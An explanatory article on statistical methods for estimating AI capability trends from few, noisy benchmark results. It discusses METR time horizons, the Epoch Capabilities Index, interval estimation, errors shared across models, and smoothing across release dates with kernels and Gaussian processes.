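# Estimating AI capability trends from few and noisy evaluations by pooling across time

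## What evaluation records look like and what pooling across time means

An AI evaluation is a test in which a model attempts a fixed set of tasks and a grader, often a computer program, marks each attempt. Developers, governments and forecasters judge how fast AI is advancing by plotting each model's score against its release date and drawing a line through the points. A test with few tasks gives an uncertain score, and models are released at irregular intervals, so a stretch of the line may be based on two or three uncertain points.

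Pooling across time means estimating a quantity at one date partly from measurements at other dates. Medical statisticians use it to estimate how a patient's condition changed over time from only a handful of clinic visits. AI evaluators have made little use of these methods, and it is not obvious that they carry over, because a patient's body changes between visits but a released model does not change between evaluations.

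### The record and its gaps

An evaluator's record is a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. An item is one question or task, usually scored pass or fail. When the evaluator combines many tests, each column is instead a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of items with one overall score. Each model's position in time is its release date. The numbers in this example are invented, but real records have the same layout.

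| Model | Release date | Benchmark P | Benchmark Q | Benchmark R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 2024 | 85% | 30% | |
| B | November 2024 | 93% | 48% | |
| C | June 2025 | | 71% | 12% |
| D | February 2026 | | | 35% |

The blanks follow a pattern because testers learn little from running a benchmark that is far too easy or too hard for a model. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that nearly every new model scores close to the maximum, while an old model may score zero on a hard new benchmark. Models A and D have no test in common, so comparing them requires Model C, which shares Benchmark Q with A and Benchmark R with D. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores fill only about 19% of the 6,802 cells in a full table, even though the dataset excludes models with scores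 on three benchmarks or fewer.

Evaluation records can also leave out whole models. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models on software tasks, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its results do not cover all of the most capable models, and names three recent releases it had not measured. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's public data, which cover 26 models and 228 tasks. Each line of the data set describes one attempt, giving the model, the task, the run number, whether the attempt succeeded, and how long a human professional needs for the task.

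Even the release date involves a choice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's method, uses the day the developer first publicly announced the model. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the researchers tested the closest substitutes still available and plotted them at the originals' dates.

### How uncertain one score is

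Suppose a model passes 30 of 50 independent items, a score of 60%. If its underlying chance of passing an item of this kind is $p$, then over many such tests of $n$ items the score scatters around $p$ with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.069,$$

or about 7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, which is about 14 points, so the result is compatible with anything from 46% to 74%. A competitor that passes 35 of 50 sits comfortably inside that range. More items help slowly, because the error falls with the square root of their number: 200 items bring it down to 3.5 points, and a standard error of one point takes 2,400.

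Published charts use different error bands, so it helps to check which one is shown. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmarks, plots one standard error on each side of a model's mean score over repeated runs. For most models on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, that mean comes from 16 runs. A band of one standard error on each side misses the true mean about a third of the time.

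### Capability, time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A percentage depends on the items as much as on the model. Statisticians therefore treat the score as evidence about an unobserved quantity, capability, which they infer from a model's results. The usual tool comes from educational testing. In an item response model, the chance of success depends on capability $C$ minus item difficulty $D$, through an S-shaped curve:

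$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}.$$

When a model's capability equals an item's difficulty, its chance of passing is 50%. The slope $\alpha$ sets how quickly that chance rises as capability exceeds difficulty. With $\alpha = 1$, a model one unit above an item passes it 73% of the time, and a model two units above passes 88% of the time. The curve is almost flat far from the 50% point in either direction, so a test that is much too easy or much too hard gives little information about a model's capability.

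METR's time horizon gives capability a unit that outsiders can picture. Kwa and colleagues did not infer each task's difficulty from the models' results. They used the time $t$ that skilled people needed for the task, and fitted for each model

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (\log h - \log t)}}.$$

The fitted $h$ is the time horizon, the human completion time of tasks on which the model has a predicted success rate of 50%. Nguyen and Fithian estimate GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes, and METR estimates GPT-5's at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The 50% rate is an average over quite different tasks. METR reports that among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons were four to six times shorter at an 80% success rate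 than at 50%.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader but lacks an intuitive unit. Epoch AI infers this single capability scale from scores on many benchmarks, 41 according to its *Overview*, by applying the same S-shaped curve to whole benchmarks instead of single items. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A value means nothing in isolation, but a 10-point gap is supposed to represent the same difference in capability anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI notes that when the index was launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Each value now comes with a 90% credible interval, a range that contains the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model is right. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better-justified uncertainty as a reason for the change that introduced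 these intervals.

### Curves from a few measurements: the CD4 counts

Medicine has a long-standing example of estimating trends from little data. HIV destroys CD4 cells, which help direct the immune response, so doctors track an infected patient's CD4 count over the years. A widely used extract from the Multicenter AIDS Cohort Study contains 1,881 counts from 366 men, spread over about eight and a half years around when HIV became detectable in each man. The men have between one and eleven counts each, with a median of five. Statisticians call records like these sparse longitudinal data, meaning a few noisy, irregularly timed measurements on each of many subjects. A subject is the unit that is measured repeatedly and has its own curve over time.

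Mbaka, Cao and Carey (2026), in *Estimation of Functional Principal Components from Sparse Functional Data*, write the set-up as

$$Y_{ij} = X_i(t_{ij}) + e_{ij}.$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the $j$-th count for man $i$, $X_i$ is his true curve, $t_{ij}$ is the time of the visit and $e_{ij}$ is the measurement error. Five noisy points are too few to determine a curve over eight years, but the 1,881 counts together show how the count usually falls and how men differ from one another. In this analysis, about 77% of the variation was a shift of a man's whole curve up or down, and about 21% was a difference in how steeply his count declined. We then need a man's own few points only to estimate how high his curve lies and how steep it is, which is much easier than estimating the whole curve from those points alone.

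A smoother estimates a curve at one time partly from observations at nearby times. The simplest kind is a moving average. A smoother's bandwidth is how far away in time the observations it uses can be. Borrowing strength is the broader idea of improving one estimate with data on related units or nearby times. In the CD4 data, for example, each man's estimate uses data from his own other visits and from the other 365 men. This results in shrinkage, which means that a noisy estimate moves toward a predicted value, and moves further when it is noisier.

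### One shrinkage calculation

Take the model that scored 60% on 50 items, with its standard error of 7 points. Suppose that models released shortly before and after it, tested on the same benchmark, suggest a score of 70% for a model of that date, give or take 5 points. (These figures are an illustration, not a published result.) The standard way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by its precision, which is one divided by its squared standard error. Writing $y$ and $s$ for the measured score and its standard error, and $m$ and $\tau$ for the prediction and its standard error,

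$$\text{estimate} = w\,y + (1-w)\,m, \qquad w = \frac{1/s^2}{1/s^2 + 1/\tau^2}.$$

The precisions are 1/49 for the measured score and 1/25 for the prediction, so their weights are 0.34 and 0.66. The combined estimate is 66.6%, with a standard error of 4.1 points, compared with 7 for the score alone. If the model had scored 60% on 500 items, the score's standard error would have been 2.2 points and its weight 0.84, giving a combined estimate of 61.6%, much closer to the score than to the prediction.

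This gain depends on the prediction being as accurate as its stated error implies. If the model's true level is 60%, because it is weaker than its contemporaries, the combined estimate is 6.6 points too high on average. With the remaining noise included, its typical error is 7.0 points, no better than the raw score's. So a prediction that is off by ten points, twice its stated standard error, eliminates the benefit, but the reported error would still be 4.1 points.

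The formula also assumes that the errors in $y$ and $m$ are independent, which may well be false when the models take the same test. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors in different models' horizons are highly correlated, because a set of tasks that happens to be hard lowers the estimate for every model. Averaging over neighbouring models does not reduce this shared error.

### A patient has a curve, a released model is one point

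The man with five CD4 counts has his own curve, and each visit adds information about its course. A model released with fixed weights (the numbers learned in training, which determine its behaviour) does not change, so it is a single point on a chart of capability against release date. Its developer can test it again next month, or on ten times as many items, to measure its capability more precisely, but these tests add no information about change over time.

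For AI models, "nearby times" always means other models. Pooling works for CD4 counts partly because each man is measured several times, so it can draw on the continuity of a single body. Without such repeated measurements, pooling AI evaluations has to rely on the resemblance between one release and the next. That resemblance may be strong, since successive models often come from the same developer and similar methods, but it is an assumption about the industry.

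Current practice leaves the assumption out of the estimates. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR uses release dates to plot the horizons but not to fit them, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* makes no assumption about how capability relates to release date. Shuffling the dates among the models would leave every horizon and every ECI value unchanged. Analysts use the dates only afterwards, when they draw a trend through the finished estimates.

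This restraint can help analysts notice a change in the trend. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, lay significantly above the long-run trend in Kwa and colleagues' data, which they read as a possible sign that progress had sped up. Shrinking o3's estimate toward that trend would have made the model look more ordinary and any acceleration harder to see. But a model that stands out on a small test may have been lucky, and an analyst who ignores results from models released around the same time cannot correct for that.

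### Three different things to estimate

How much pooling helps depends on which quantity the analyst wants to estimate. People read at least three from the same capability chart, and the data can determine one precisely while leaving another very uncertain.

A developer or regulator making a decision about a model needs to know that model's capability, but the estimate can be very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite had few tasks at the top of the range, and METR came to label all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November 2026 it published a new capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The suite now includes tasks that would take people far longer,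 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The level of the frontier at a date is the capability of the best models then available. On 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the ECI, with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 just behind at 166. Less than a month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, described those two newer models as the leaders. An untested model can be the best available without anyone knowing. Picking the highest of several noisy scores also introduces bias, because the top scorer tends to be a model whose errors raised its score. If two equally capable models each take a separate 50-item test with a standard error of 7 points, the higher score will on average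 exceed their true level by about 4 points.

The rate of progress is the slope of the trend, which doesn't change when an error multiplies every horizon by the same factor. If flawed human timings make every horizon 2.3 times too long, for example, each point moves up by the same distance on a logarithmic chart and the doubling time stays the same. This is why Kwa and colleagues, who found a doubling every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240), put more trust in the slope than in any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole analysis. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28 to 47% when failed human attempts were counted, and a systematic timing error as large as the spread between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3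 in either direction.

Errors that grow or shrink along the scale do not cancel in this way. ErnestScribbler describes one that the available data could not rule out. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, the human times for those tasks are too short relative to the rest, and the doubling time is wrong too. Using human time as the unit creates a similar problem. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI models as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same on the chart.

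## The error in a single model's score

A smoother uses the standard error of each model's score to set that score's weight. If a standard error is too small, a lucky result gets too much weight and pulls the curve toward it. Part of the error is also common to every model's score, so an analyst needs to know both how large the error is and how much of it the models share.

### When the usual formula fails

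The formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ is adequate for a model that passes 30 of 50 items, but it is unreliable when the pass rate is near 0 or 1. If a model passes all 20 items of a benchmark, its estimated $p$ is 1, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. Weighting by precision would then give this result infinite weight.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, trace the failure to the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent measurements is approximately normally distributed. Small benchmarks have too few items for the approximation to hold. The researchers simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3 to 100 items with known success rates and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. With 100 items, 95% intervals from the standard formula contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the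 observed results at random and takes the interval from the spread of the recalculated scores, also did badly. A perfect score stays perfect in every resample, so its interval has zero width.

They recommend two replacements. One is the Wilson score interval,

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed score and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The other is a Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that every success rate is equally likely. After $S$ passes on $n$ items, it is the middle 95% of a Beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+n-S$. Worked examples show where the choice matters:

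| Result | Standard 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 50 | 46% to 74% | 46% to 72% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

The Bayesian intervals for these results agree with Wilson's to within about a point. The standard formula is fairly accurate in the middle of the scale, but scores on a saturating benchmark cluster at the top, where the formula is less accurate. A smoother can avoid this problem by using the numbers of passes and attempts instead of a percentage and its standard error.

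Bowyer and colleagues tested Bayesian intervals on simulated models that were much stronger or weaker than the intervals' starting assumption implied. The intervals generally covered the truth at least as often as the standard ones, which addresses the common objection that the starting assumption is arbitrary. The researchers accept that the standard formula works for benchmarks with thousands of items.

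Some items come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text. A model that finds the passage hard will probably miss most of the questions, so ten questions about it carry less information than ten unrelated ones. In the simulations, only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate produced intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

### METR's fit and its interval

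The tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) are clustered in this way, with 228 tasks in 79 families. They range from about a second to more than 20 hours of human work. Only 31 would take a person 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those and used estimates for the other 26.

METR makes several attempts at each task with each model, usually six to eight, and then fits the S-shaped curve. As Barry explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), the fit chooses each model's time horizon $h$ and slope $\beta$ to maximise

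$$\sum_{t} w_t \left[ S_t \log p_t + (1 - S_t)\log(1 - p_t) \right].$$

Here $S_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeeded, and $p_t$ is the curve's predicted success rate. The weight $w_t$ is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the task's family, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a lone task instead of sixteen times. The slope $\beta$ determines the distance between horizons at different success rates. The 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$, so with a slope of 0.6 it is about a tenth of the 50% horizon $h$.

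METR calculates the interval with a three-level bootstrap. It draws 79 families at random from the original 79, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others drop out. It draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way, then recalculates the weights and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the fitted horizons form the interval. A sample of 79 families is within the range of sizes where Bowyer and colleagues found that the bootstrap understates uncertainty, though they did not test it on fitted curves.

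Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of about 12 hours has an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 2.3 below the estimate and 5.5 above it. The interval is lopsided because the suite had few tasks that the model could not do. Cotra counts 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. When a bootstrap draw leaves out most of the tasks that the model kept failing, there is little data on the length at which it stops succeeding, and the fitted horizon rises sharply. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the part of the interval above 30 hours is extrapolation.

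METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026, together with its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A smoother should treat such a measurement more like a lower bound than a number with equal error on both sides. Adding longer tasks helps. When METR raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times. Even so, the full title of Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update says capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

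### More attempts add little

A model's repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent given how long the task takes humans, about 60% of the sets of attempts in METR's data would be all passes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%. Tasks differ in how well they suit a model, for reasons that human completion time does not capture.

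Suppose that any two attempts by a model at the same task have correlation $\rho$. Then $n$ attempts carry as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, eight attempts are worth 1.8, and no number of attempts is worth more than 2. Money spent on a new task usually buys more precision than the same money spent on further attempts at an old one. An analyst who enters every attempt as a separate observation will also get a standard error that is far too small.

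When METR changed its testing software in January 2026, it compared five models on the older task suite in both Vivaria, its own system, and Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. The comparison helps show how much horizons vary when the tasks stay the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, Claude Opus 4.5's was 289 and 270, and GPT-4o's was 9.2 and 6.0. Chance doesn't explain all of these differences, since GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts and tools suited them better. But all the differences were small compared with the published intervals, which also allow for a different choice of tasks. Sonnet 4.5's interval in Vivaria ran from 56 to 247 minutes.

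### A handful of tasks can move a horizon

Barry thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. The suite has few tasks at any given length, so a horizon depends on which kinds of work happen to be common at that length.

METR keeps most of its tasks private but has published 34 of them. Removing those 34 changed most models' time horizons by 5 to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, which would have been one explanation for the larger drop. METR's simple checks also found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks behind the difference.

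Those tasks came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research problems in which the model has to optimise something. METR's suite includes five of these problems. On one, Opus 4.5 failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 passed every attempt. On three more, success rates rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Opus 4.6 is generally good at optimisation, so Barry regards its high scores as legitimate and the fall as an illustration of how much a few tasks can matter. Neither horizon is the correct one, but the first gives more weight to optimisation, at which this model excels.

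### The shape of the curve

METR's curve implies that a model with a long horizon almost never fails a very short task. Real models occasionally do, and the fitting method penalises these failures heavily. A failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 units where the curve predicts 99.9% success, compared with 2.3 units where it predicts 90%. These failures therefore make the fitted curve shallower. For a model near the top of the suite, few long tasks constrain the curve, so a shallower slope moves the 50% point to a longer task length.

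Barry demonstrated the effect by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A similar distortion affected METR's published results until March 2026, when METR removed a term in the fit that favoured shallow slopes. The change lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

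Barry also tried eleven other ways of estimating the success rate, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, flexible splines and a rolling average. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. The estimates for most other models varied less. METR's bootstrap doesn't capture this variation because it refits the same kind of curve every time.

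Nguyen and Fithian gave all models a common slope, which Barry had found to predict unseen task families best, and let task difficulty rise unevenly with human time. The strongest models' curves hardly changed, but those of six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes moved substantially, some outside METR's 95% intervals. A standard error that ignores the choice of curve can therefore be too small in the middle of the scale as well as at the top.

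### Errors in the human times

METR's measure of a task's difficulty is itself an estimate. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of people who completed the task, and typically about four people try each one. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate of the time. Kwa's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) notes that using the arithmetic mean instead would make the times about 25% longer, and that counting failed human attempts as evidence of length would also raise them.

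Barry measured the random part of this error by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing experts' guesses with later timings. About 80% of individual times were within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and about 80% of guesses were within a factor of 4. On a natural log scale, the standard deviation is 0.78 for one person's time and 1.05 for a guess. Averaging four people's times reduces the 0.78 to 0.39.

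Random errors in the recorded task times still bias the horizons. Some tasks rank among the longest only because their recorded times are too long, and a model that passes one of them gets credit for a harder task than it did. As a simple first remedy, Barry capped every task at 8 hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

The second remedy was SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation. Nobody can remove the noise from the human times, but an analyst can add more and watch what happens. Barry multiplied the task lengths by random factors, with $\lambda$ times the variance already present, and created 200 such datasets for each value of $\lambda$. Refitting the horizons showed how they grew with the added noise:

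$$\frac{h(\lambda)}{h(0)} = e^{b\lambda}.$$

The original data correspond to $\lambda = 0$ and noise-free data would correspond to $\lambda = -1$, so the corrected horizon is $h(0)\,e^{-b}$. For Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes.

That figure is rough, because it comes from extending a trend into a region where no data can exist. Adding about as much noise as the data already contained sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. Barry could not rule out any true correction between zero and 60%. When all models shared a common slope, the correction was only 6%, but the corrected horizon was similar, at 7 hours 51 minutes.

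METR's intervals treat the human times as exact. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, also treated them as exact for lack of the raw data, and warned that the resulting intervals were too narrow. ErnestScribbler propagated the uncertainty in the human times and found that the horizons' intervals widened by 14%. This increase is modest given that errors in the human times can shift the estimates themselves by a third or more, and widening the intervals does little to address that bias.

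### Error that every model shares

METR uses the same tasks and the same human times for all models, so an error in either affects every model's horizon. Luck in individual attempts affects only one model's horizon, as does an unusual strength in one area, such as Opus 4.6's in optimisation.

Write the error in a model's log horizon as $u + e_j$, where $u$ is the same for all models and $e_j$ belongs to model $j$ alone. If these parts are independent and have variances $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the average error over $J$ models has variance

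$$\sigma_u^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{J}.$$

The second term shrinks as the number of models grows and the first does not. Suppose that each model's horizon is uncertain by a factor of 2 in each direction, as METR's often are. The table gives the 95% uncertainty in the average level of several models, first with independent errors and then with half of the variance shared. (The half is an assumption for illustration.)

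| Models averaged | All errors independent | Half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 2.00 | factor of 2.00 |
| 5 | factor of 1.36 | factor of 1.71 |
| 25 | factor of 1.15 | factor of 1.65 |
| No limit | factor of 1.00 | factor of 1.63 |

An analyst who wrongly assumed that the models' errors were independent would report the level of 25 models as accurate to within 15%, when it could be off by 65%. A smoother that averages neighbouring releases has the same weakness, and its curve would look steady because the shared error moves all the points together. Leaving out one model and predicting it from the others would not reveal the problem, because the same error affects the model left out.

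An analyst can't tell from METR's published intervals how much of the error is shared across models, because METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model. The analyst could estimate the shared error from task choice by repeatedly drawing a set of task families and tasks, refitting every model on each set, and measuring how much the models' horizons rise and fall together across draws. Estimating the shared error from the human times would require a separate simulation that applies each altered set of times to all models at once.

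The shared term $u$ cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's, which makes it easier to tell which model is stronger. Kwa accordingly describes the error bars for comparisons between models as somewhat smaller than those for a single model's horizon. Bowyer and colleagues similarly recommend comparing two models item by item on the same questions, because the items' difficulty largely cancels.

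### Why the slope is safer than the level

A trend line is built from such differences. If $x_j$ is the release date of model $j$ and $y_j$ its log horizon, the slope of the least-squares line is

$$\frac{\sum_j (x_j - \bar x)\,y_j}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar x)^2},$$

where $\bar x$ is the average release date. Adding the same error $u$ to every $y_j$ adds $u\sum_j (x_j - \bar x)$ to the numerator. The deviations from an average sum to zero, so the slope stays as it was. This is why the doubling times in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis barely moved, even when a systematic timing error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

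A factor of 2.3 does shift the date at which the trend reaches a given horizon, by 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues estimated. Moss argues that METR overstates 80% horizons roughly tenfold because it ignores how much tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. Moss still finds that this moves forecasts by no more than about a year, because horizons grow fast enough to make up a large error in level quickly.

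An error that grows with task length alters the slope of the trend, and its effect depends on the range of task lengths the trend covers. Suppose the recorded times are accurate for short tasks but twice too long for the longest ones. METR's suite covers a roughly 10,000-fold range of task lengths, or about 13 doublings. Over that range, the error adds one false doubling, so the true doubling time is about 8% longer than the estimate. Kwa relies on this wide range to argue that such errors barely affect the long-run trend.

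The same error distorts the estimated trend much more over a shorter period. If it builds up entirely while the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours, the measured rise is four doublings but the real one is only three, so the true doubling time is a third longer than the estimate. Kwa relays a similar warning from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could have led METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. Barry's noise correction suggests, though very uncertainly, that recent growth was overestimated, because it left the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5 almost unchanged but cut that of Opus 4.6 by about a third.

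## Smoothing a single series of releases

An analyst who has a horizon and a standard error for each model can use neighbouring releases to estimate the curve that runs through them. Let $x_j$ be the release date of model $j$ in months, $y_j$ the natural logarithm of its measured horizon and $s_j$ the standard error of $y_j$. On this scale an error of 0.1 is roughly 10%, and 0.69 is a factor of two. A measurement can miss the curve $f$ for two reasons:

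$$y_j = f(x_j) + v_j + e_j.$$

Here $e_j$ is measurement error, with standard deviation $s_j$. The term $v_j$ is how far the model's true capability is above or below the curve at its date, with standard deviation $\sigma_v$ across models.

An evaluator can estimate $s_j$ from one model's results, but estimating $\sigma_v$ requires many models, because it measures their scatter around the curve. Leaving out $\sigma_v$ gives precisely measured models too much influence. METR's interval for o3, 74 to 201 minutes, implies a standard error of about 0.25, compared with 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.6. Weights of $1/s_j^2$ would make o3 count about six times as much as Opus 4.6. If $\sigma_v$ is 0.3, the correct weights are $1/(s_j^2 + \sigma_v^2)$, and o3 counts only about three times as much.

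### Local linear regression

Local linear regression estimates the curve at a date $x$ by fitting a straight line in which models released near that date count most. It chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_j \frac{K\!\left(\frac{x_j - x}{h}\right)}{s_j^2 + \sigma_v^2}\,\bigl[y_j - a - b(x_j - x)\bigr]^2.$$

The fitted $a$ estimates $f(x)$, and the fitted $b$ estimates the slope of the trend at $x$. The analyst then moves to the next date and fits a new line. The kernel $K$ falls with distance, and $h$ is the bandwidth. With the common choice $K(u) = e^{-u^2/2}$, a model released one bandwidth away from the date counts 61% as much as one released on it, and a model two bandwidths away counts 14% as much. *Nonparametric Identification of Spatial Treatment Effect Boundaries* (2025), an economics paper on bank branch consolidation, uses the same formula without the error variances.

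"Smooth" here means the curve is nearly straight over a stretch about as long as the bandwidth. The method doesn't require a particular overall shape, so the doubling time can change gradually over the years.

The known error variances enter only through the weights. In practice, these variances are never exactly right, and the curve is never exactly straight within the window. *Spatial adaptation in heteroscedastic regression* (2009) handles both problems together and chooses the bandwidth from the data. However, it uses a separate variance for each point, so it does not account for an error that all the points share.

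### Choosing the bandwidth

A wide bandwidth averages away more noise but flattens any bend in the curve. In the middle of a series, with the kernel above, the two effects are approximately

$$\text{bias} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 f''(x), \qquad \text{variance} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2\sqrt{\pi}\,r h}.$$

The curvature $f''(x)$ is how fast the slope changes, $r$ is the number of models released per month, and $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of one model around the curve. If growth is exactly exponential, the log horizon has no curvature, so the widest bandwidth is best. If the growth rate rises, the bias grows with the square of the bandwidth.

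Suppose that one model comes out each month, that $\sigma$ is 0.5, and that growth speeds up steadily, with the doubling time falling from 7 months to 4.3 months over a year.

| Bandwidth | Bias | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 5 months | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 10 months | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

The 10-month bandwidth gives the worst estimate of the three, about 30% too high on average, even though it has the smallest standard error. An analyst who reported only the standard error would think this bandwidth was the most accurate.

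More data justify a smaller bandwidth, but only slightly. *Universal local linear kernel estimators in nonparametric regression* (2022) gives the standard result that the best bandwidth shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/5}$, where $n$ is the number of observations. Halving the bandwidth therefore takes 32 times as many models over the same period.

The formula for the best bandwidth needs the curvature, which the analyst doesn't know. The usual way round this is leave-one-out cross-validation. For each candidate bandwidth, the analyst removes one model, predicts it from the rest, and repeats this for every model. The chosen bandwidth minimises

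$$CV(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \bigl[y_j - \hat f_{-j}(x_j)\bigr]^2,$$

where $\hat f_{-j}$ is the curve fitted without model $j$. With unequal errors it makes sense to divide each squared miss by $s_j^2 + \sigma_v^2$, so that a badly measured model doesn't decide the matter.

Cross-validation can make a very short bandwidth look more accurate than it is when the remaining models include a near-copy of the one left out. Two versions of one model, released a few weeks apart, share strengths that the wider industry lacks, so each predicts the other well. Barry faced the same problem when analyzing, for METR, how success falls with task length. Because similar tasks would have made prediction too easy, Barry left out whole families of tasks at a time. The analysis compared several curves, including LOESS, a local linear regression whose window always holds a fixed share of the data, in this case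 half. LOESS predicted the missing families about as well as most of the S-shaped curves did. For a series of releases, the equivalent precaution is to leave out a whole generation of related models.

Such a flexible method can also fail to produce an estimate. When Barry added noise to the task lengths, some LOESS curves for Opus 4.6 never crossed 50%, so they gave no time horizon.

### Gaussian processes

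A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves. The analyst specifies an expected curve $\mu(x)$, such as a straight line in logs, and a rule for how departures from it at different dates go together. A common rule is the covariance

$$k(x, x') = A^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The amplitude $A$ sets how far the curve typically departs from $\mu$, and the length scale $\ell$ acts as the bandwidth. The curve is smooth in the sense that its departures from $\mu$ are similar at nearby dates. With a length scale of 6 months, the correlation is 0.92 between departures 2.5 months apart and 0.14 between departures a year apart.

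Given the measurements, the estimate at date $x$ and its variance are

$$\hat f(x) = \mu(x) + k_x^{\top}(K + S)^{-1}(y - \mu),$$

$$\text{Var} = k(x,x) - k_x^{\top}(K + S)^{-1}k_x.$$

In these formulas, $y - \mu$ lists the gaps between the measured and expected values, $K$ is now the matrix of covariances between the models' dates, and $k_x$ holds the covariances between $x$ and those dates. The matrix $S$ has each model's $s_j^2 + \sigma_v^2$ on its diagonal. If there is only one model, released on date $x$, the estimate moves from $\mu$ toward the measurement by the fraction $A^2/(A^2 + s^2 + \sigma_v^2)$, which is ordinary shrinkage.

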